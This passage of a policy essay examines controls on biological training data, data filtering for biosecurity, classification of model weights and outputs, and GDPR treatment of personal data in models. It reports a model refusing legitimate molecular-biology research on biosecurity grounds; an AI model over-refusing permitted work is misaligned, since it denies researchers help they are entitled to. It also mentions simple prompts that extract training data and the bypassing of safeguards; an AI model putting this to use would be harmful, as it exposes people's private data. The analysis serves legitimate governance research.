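Most biological data would be at Level 0 and stay open. At the highest levels, scientists would run their software on the data inside secure computer systems, and staff would check the results before anything left.

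A new Pathogen Data Board would turn the levels into specific rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. These procedures would avoid some weaknesses of security classification, where an outsider may have to sue and then persuade a judge who defers to the agency.

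The proposal accounts for combinations in several ways. It addresses association by moving some data to a higher level when someone pairs a virus's genetic sequence with measurements of what the virus does. The board could also set limits by quantity to address accumulation. Data providers could watch for users who combine datasets in unusual ways, but unless providers share their records, each will see only what users take from its own collection.

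More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data to prevent harmful uses of AI, though not these particular levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports the central argument that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web. The experiments on protein models strengthen this argument, because filtering one model's training data does little if anyone can supply the missing data later. Controlling the data therefore also helps keep the filtering effective. Producing such data also takes laboratories and expertise, while Bloomfield and colleagues expect computing power and programming skill to be widely available.

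The scheme assumes that models will need measurements of how viruses behave, because behaviour is hard to predict from genetic sequences alone. Its proponents acknowledge that this may be wrong. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences, and if that becomes common, the higher levels would restrict the wrong data. The levels are also vaguely defined. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", but they define their own levels by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They leave it to the board to replace this with an objective standard.

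The most concrete criticism is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) imagines the levels in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks others were publishing measurements that might belong at Level 3 or 4. Vaccine developers used such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

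The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) suggests that expert panels could make this possible. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and a panel might not have met in time. A better rule might make data on any newly discovered human virus open by default for a fixed period, unless the panel objected. This would favour speed when the facts are least certain, at the risk of releasing something dangerous.

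Other countries could also undermine the scheme by publishing what the United States restricts. According to Lawfare, most of the data at the higher levels come from the United States, so American rules could still do a lot at first. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a more lasting problem, which is that data are easy to copy and an unregulated model could generate synthetic data that teach other models the same knowledge.

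An alternative is to control access to the finished tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes checking users more carefully for riskier tools. This would work whatever data the developer used, but only while the developer controls access to the model. Data controls are more useful for models that anyone can download.

### Costs to science, defence and openness

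Filtering training data can make a model less useful to scientists in ways that a general test would miss. Some of the models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text gave fluent but false answers, for example by linking dry lips to heart disease. Users who get such an answer may not realize they should look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

Refusals can also block legitimate work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports a small test that asked models for research on a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while an earlier Claude model and several freely downloadable ones answered. But a company can quickly correct an overcautious refusal or make an exception for a hospital laboratory, and neither fix would help if the model had never learned the material.

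Defenders need some of the same knowledge as attackers. A model that lacks information about how viruses evade the immune system will be of little help in designing vaccines against them. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's contribution to biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses.

Filtering can also make it harder to train a model to refuse only certain questions. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents and then taught the model to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary questions almost as often. Removing only the medical words avoided this. The model learned to refuse questions about a subject it did not know, but it had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

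Developers could limit what defenders lose from filtering by offering two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, and they found that a developer could add the missing material later without retraining from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping only the filtered model and connecting it to a restricted library when a verified scientist is using it. The model's ability to use new documents, which is a weakness when anyone can supply them, then becomes an advantage. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of biology test questions, similarly recommends that developers remove its most restricted category from training data, reserve another for verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leave the rest open. It also notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed such checks on users for AI biosecurity.

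Filtering with lasting effects could let developers release weights they would otherwise keep private, which would help researchers who cannot afford to train their own models. But outsiders usually cannot tell what a filter has removed. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive and copyright reasons. OpenAI, however, has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data of a model it released openly.

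Some of this secrecy is justified. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but, as a precaution, not their dataset of filtered material. A file of everything a good filter flags as dangerous would save an attacker a lot of work, like the Nth Country physicists' reading list. But without that file, a virologist cannot find out whether a company has discarded a decade of harmless research. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that large developers disclose their training datasets to an outside evaluator. If the evaluator also received the removed documents, it could check a sample for mistakes without publishing the collection.

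## Whether a trained model counts as a compilation of its training data

Suppose the US Navy trains a language model on 5,000 unclassified reports, including the Arctic laboratory's battery notice, visitor log and harbour schedule. An analyst asks the model what the laboratory is building and gets the answer "probably a device for listening under ice". That fact is secret and does not appear in any of the reports.

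The Navy could try to protect the reports, the model's weights or the answer. Classifying the collection of reports would not protect copies that are already public. If the Navy classified the weights, every user would need a clearance, even for routine tasks. If it classified only the answer, the model could stay in general use, but anyone with access could ask the same question again.

In 2024 Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said he could "theorize pretty confidently" that models might combine unclassified data into classified information. His example, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, was scattered operational details that together show where a unit will be and when. He also doubted that anyone could trust a model's apparent secrets to be real. His team was writing a classification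 guide for language models, and an interagency group was working on guidelines for the whole government. The Pentagon's January 2025 manual still gave officials no method for assessing aggregation by AI.

Tal Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) describes Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that the defence contractor Scale AI fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and intelligence guides. It is in experimental and operational use on classified government networks.

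### Memorised text and learned patterns

A model has memorised a passage if someone can extract it word for word, or nearly so. Researchers often test for this by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether it continues with the original text. Memorisation is more likely when a passage appears many times in the training data or has unusual wording. A model generalises, by contrast, when it learns a pattern from many documents and can apply it to a case that none of them describes.

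Models reproduce some existing text even when no one is trying to extract it. Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) by giving popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and comparing the results with text on the web. For some kinds of task, up to 15% of the output consisted of snippets of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. People writing the same kinds of text reproduced much less. Fifty characters is about nine words, so many of the snippets may have been stock phrases, but in the worst cases the entire response already existed online.

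Facts fall between these two categories. A model may correctly give a person's diagnosis in a sentence that appears in no document. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), a presentation by two officials of Germany's federal data protection authority, deliberately counts such paraphrases as memorisation. That makes sense for privacy, since a paraphrase exposes the patient as much as a quotation does.

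All 5,000 of the Navy's reports are unclassified, so a model that could only recite them would reveal nothing secret. The risk is that a model could infer the secret by combining them, much as GPT-3.5 worked out which city a label stood for from data that gave distances but never named the city. Removing duplicate documents would make the model less likely to recite a report, but might not stop it from inferring the secret. A model trained on personnel files, by contrast, could do serious harm by repeating just one of them.

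### The intelligence agencies' interim guidance

American intelligence agencies have had to decide whether to treat a model like a file. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, limits how these agencies collect, keep and share information, particularly about Americans. Each agency applies it through guidelines that the attorney general approves. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, which explains how these rules apply to large general-purpose models. The guidance covers privacy and does not address when to classify a model.

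Under the guidance, an agency that acquires a commercial model does not generally "collect" its training data, even if the data include information about Americans. An exception may apply if the agency can obtain the data in their original form and has the authority and intent to do so. According to The Spokesman-Review, Biden's legal team worried that applying the privacy rules to every purchase would severely limit agencies' ability to experiment.

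An agency faces stricter rules if it trains a model further on information covered by its guidelines, or connects the model to a database of such information. It must then follow those guidelines, including any relevant rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing the information. Rules on searching the original data can also apply to analysts' prompts to the trained model.

Getting an answer from a model can also count as collection. If a prompt returns information that the agency does not appear to hold, and someone copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume that it has collected it. Information the agency already holds does not normally count again. This rule is hard to apply to inferences. Ten of an agency's files might together show that an American is seriously ill, although none of them mentions an illness. In one sense the agency already has the information, but nobody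 there knew about the illness until the model combined the files. It would be safer to treat the conclusion as newly collected, because otherwise an agency could learn any number of private facts from its own files without triggering the presumption.

### Feldman's case against rules for records

Feldman, a law student at Yale, accepts the guidance on buying models but argues that the rules on training them cannot work. The rules assume that information consists of separate records that someone can find, share and delete. Training leaves no such records in the model, only a changed set of weights. Feldman uses the Defense Department's guidelines to show what goes wrong:

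- **Retention.** The department may keep information about Americans that nobody has evaluated for no more than five years. If one document in the training data is due for deletion, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because it has no reliable way to remove that document's influence without retraining.
- **Dissemination.** Staff may share such information only with people who need it. Applied to a model, this could mean that every user needs permission to see millions of training documents, even if the model never repeats any of them. An agency also cannot share a smaller part of a model, as it can with a file.
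- **Querying.** Analysts must keep their searches narrow and justify them in writing. But a prompt makes a model generate text and does not look up a stored record.

Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to conclude that they cannot train their own models. Agencies would then depend on commercial models whose training data they usually cannot inspect. Agencies could also leave a model's weights unchanged and have a search tool fetch documents for each question, which makes the old rules easier to apply. Feldman considers this legally safer but says such systems are slower and may perform worse than a model trained for the task.

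The rules on retention and querying seem more workable than this suggests. An agency could train only on information that it has evaluated and may keep, or retire a model when the oldest unevaluated document is five years old. At the current pace of progress, few models will remain in use that long. Early deletion would still be a problem, for instance if an agency found that it had collected a file unlawfully. Under the querying rules, nobody needs a written justification to have a memo translated, but an analyst who asks a model what a particular American thinks of the government has the same purpose whether the model looks up a record or generates an answer. The objection on dissemination is harder to answer, because a model has no smaller part that an agency could share.

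Memorisation weakens the claim that a model learns from documents without storing them. Feldman concedes that models sometimes repeat training text, but argues that private training, output filters, adversarial testing and records of what the model produces can make the risk manageable. He proposes a safe harbour for models that are shown not to memorise, pass rigorous tests and filter out personal details. In the longer term, the guidelines would distinguish between storing a document and learning from it, and compliance would depend on "what the user sees".

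A model could meet the conditions of this safe harbour and still expose people by inference. Even if it memorised no files and never printed a name, its output could reveal to an analyst that the author of an anonymous complaint is the only woman in a particular office. A rule about what users see could cover that output, but only if it applied to what users could infer as well as to the personal details shown. An output filter also protects people only while the agency controls access, because someone who steals the weights can run them without the filter.

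Fetching documents with a search tool, the alternative the agencies prefer, does not solve the Navy's problem either. The tool can withhold documents that a user is not allowed to see, but all three records about the Arctic laboratory are unclassified, so it would not withhold any of them. The model could combine them in its prompt at least as easily as in its weights.

The guidance's lawyers promised to review it every six months. When Feldman wrote in 2026, the government had not published a revised version.

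### Personal data in the weights

The same question arises under the GDPR. If a model's weights contain personal data, anyone who stores the model may have to give people access to their data, and correct or delete it on request. If not, people's rights apply only to the training data and to the finished system's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, took the second view in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) points out that models split text into fragments before processing it. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the weights reflect how these fragments tend to combine. According to the paper, the fragments and the relationships between them do not identify anyone, unlike an IP address, whose purpose is to single out a device.

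The argument from fragments is unconvincing because an ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers that mean nothing individually. The test, as with Quist's cut-up photograph, is whether anyone can put the pieces back together.

HmbBfDI had a better argument on that point, based on the *Breyer* ruling that data are not personal if identifying someone would take disproportionate effort or break the law. Extracting training data from a model takes expertise, and an attacker needs the original data to check whether the output was memorized or made up. Deliberately bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. But someone who gets a correct home address from a chatbot can use it without knowing where it came from. The legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch also disputes that extraction is so difficult, noting in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen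 Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025) that users can get training data out of chatbots with prompts as simple as "Who is…".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected Hamburg's general rule five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the developer did not intend this. A model trained on personal data therefore does not always count as anonymous, and regulators must decide case by case.

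A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into its training, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through prompts, intentionally or not. As with other data, regulators consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model that only a company's employees can access may need less testing than one open to the public. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

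A developer that claims its model is anonymous must document the evidence. If a regulator cannot confirm that the safeguards work, it can find that the developer has failed to show compliance. Whereas an agency in an American records case can often win by asserting that a combination would be dangerous, the developer must show that its combination of data is safe. That requirement is reasonable because outsiders seldom know what went into the model, but it is very strict for a model trained on much of the web. In its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the HmbBfDI called the required level of scrutiny demanding and said that it had generally not yet been reached in practice.

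The EDPB's test covers not only memorised passages but also personal data, accurate or not, that someone obtains from a model by statistical inference. But it protects only people whose data was used to train the model. An anonymous model could still infer the illness of someone whose data was not used in training from posts that a user pasted into the prompt. The GDPR might apply to the prompt and the answer, but classifying the weights as anonymous would not address that risk.

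Hamburg's commissioner may have abandoned his earlier view. Pesch's *AI hot mess* reports that he did so at a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025, where a consumer organisation was trying to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. This account comes from two people who attended, one of whom was on the consumer organisation's side. The official minutes mention that the commissioner made a statement but not what he said. His own account of the hearing, in HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, discusses whether Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and how users could object. The court allowed the training to go ahead.

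Germany's federal regulator asked for views in summer 2025 and evaluated 30 responses. According to Bortnikov and Gosten, one-sixth of respondents said that a language model can never be anonymous, one-sixth said that it always is, and two-thirds wanted to judge by context. The law firm VISCHER also judges by context. Its *Language models with and without personal data* describes the prompt as the key that identifies someone, so whether a model is anonymous depends on whether people are likely to use such a prompt in a given application. A tool that only transcribes voice messages is much less likely to reveal a stranger's details than a public chatbot, even if both run on the same weights.

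This is sensible for deciding how a company may use a model, but less so for deciding whether it may publish one. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls which prompts people use, so it is safest to assume that the model will be prompted by someone like Quist's expert reader, with plenty of time.

Deletion is difficult whichever view prevails. In the German consultation, 76% of respondents favoured handling people's requests through filters and other controls on the system, while only 4% thought that existing methods could remove information from the weights. One respondent said that even if a developer deleted every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still learn the character from copies and references. Pesch, by contrast, considers removal laborious but usually possible. However, removing one person's data can make it easier to extract data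 about the people whose data remains.

Two copyright rulings in November 2025 show that whether a model contains copies of its training data depends heavily on what that model can reproduce. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of nine German song lyrics, because simple prompts brought them back almost word for word. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores a simplified version of a recording. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that the weights of Stability AI's image model "do not store an infringing copy". In *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the law firm Simmons & Simmons prefers the London court's reasoning, arguing that an output is not the same as an input.

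Both courts could be right about the models before them. A model may store a few famous songs in recoverable form and retain only general patterns from millions of other works. On this view, a model is a compilation only of the material it has memorised, and it has learned from the rest more as a reader would.

### Classifying the weights or the answer

Obama's order covers information in any physical form, so officials could classify the Navy's model weights. They would find it harder to decide whether the weights "reveal" a secret relationship, as section 1.7(e) requires for a compilation. An official can read a file of reports to see what it shows, but must run the model to get anything intelligible from its weights. The model's answer then depends on the question, any documents supplied with it and how long the model reasons.

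The Navy could compare the model's answers before and after training, much as a court could test the battery notice. But the comparison would cover only the questions officials thought to ask, and an answer to a question about shipping might reveal a different secret.

Lugo's doubt about whether a model's secrets are real also complicates classifying individual answers. Suppose a model gives the answer "listening device" in 60 of 100 trials and "instrument for tracking whales" in the other 40. An analyst who is not cleared for the project cannot tell which is right. If an official marks only the first answer Secret, the analyst can infer from the marking that it is the right one.

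An automatic filter has a similar weakness. To recognise secret answers, it would need a list of the secrets, which would itself be extremely sensitive. If it blocked questions about the Arctic laboratory but allowed them about every other laboratory, the refusals would show where the secret was. Blocking questions about all laboratories would give away less but make the model much less useful.

Quist's distinction between mere and expert compilations fits the two extremes of a model's output. A report that the model recites is a mere copy and stays unclassified. The conclusion about the listening device resembles an expert's analysis, which officials can classify even if the sources are public. But the weights have more in common with the expert than with a list of items or a written analysis. Governments rely on clearances and secrecy agreements, like the one that bound Victor Marchetti,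 rather than classifying experts themselves. A model cannot sign an agreement, and a thief can copy it in full, so the Navy would have to control who can use the weights and who can move them.

An adversary could still run an equally good model on the same public reports. If it did, classifying the Navy's answer would mostly keep the adversary from getting official confirmation of it.

The "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons applies regardless of what the compiler added. Its wording is so broad that a correct answer about weapon design could be Restricted Data as soon as a model produced it, even on a private company's computers. But *The Progressive* case concerned one article by one writer, whereas a model can produce thousands of different answers in a day, many of them wrong. The company would need someone with a clearance to tell it which answers were secret, and each warning would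 confirm that an answer was right, as the government's lawsuit did for Howard Morland.

It is also unclear how the rule would apply to weights that could produce a secret answer but have not yet done so. If the weights counted as Restricted Data, the same reasoning might cover any model that was good enough at physics. If they did not, a company could lawfully publish a model that would give anyone an answer the company could not lawfully publish itself. Either way, the rule would not help the Arctic laboratory, whose case involves a listening device rather than a nuclear weapon.
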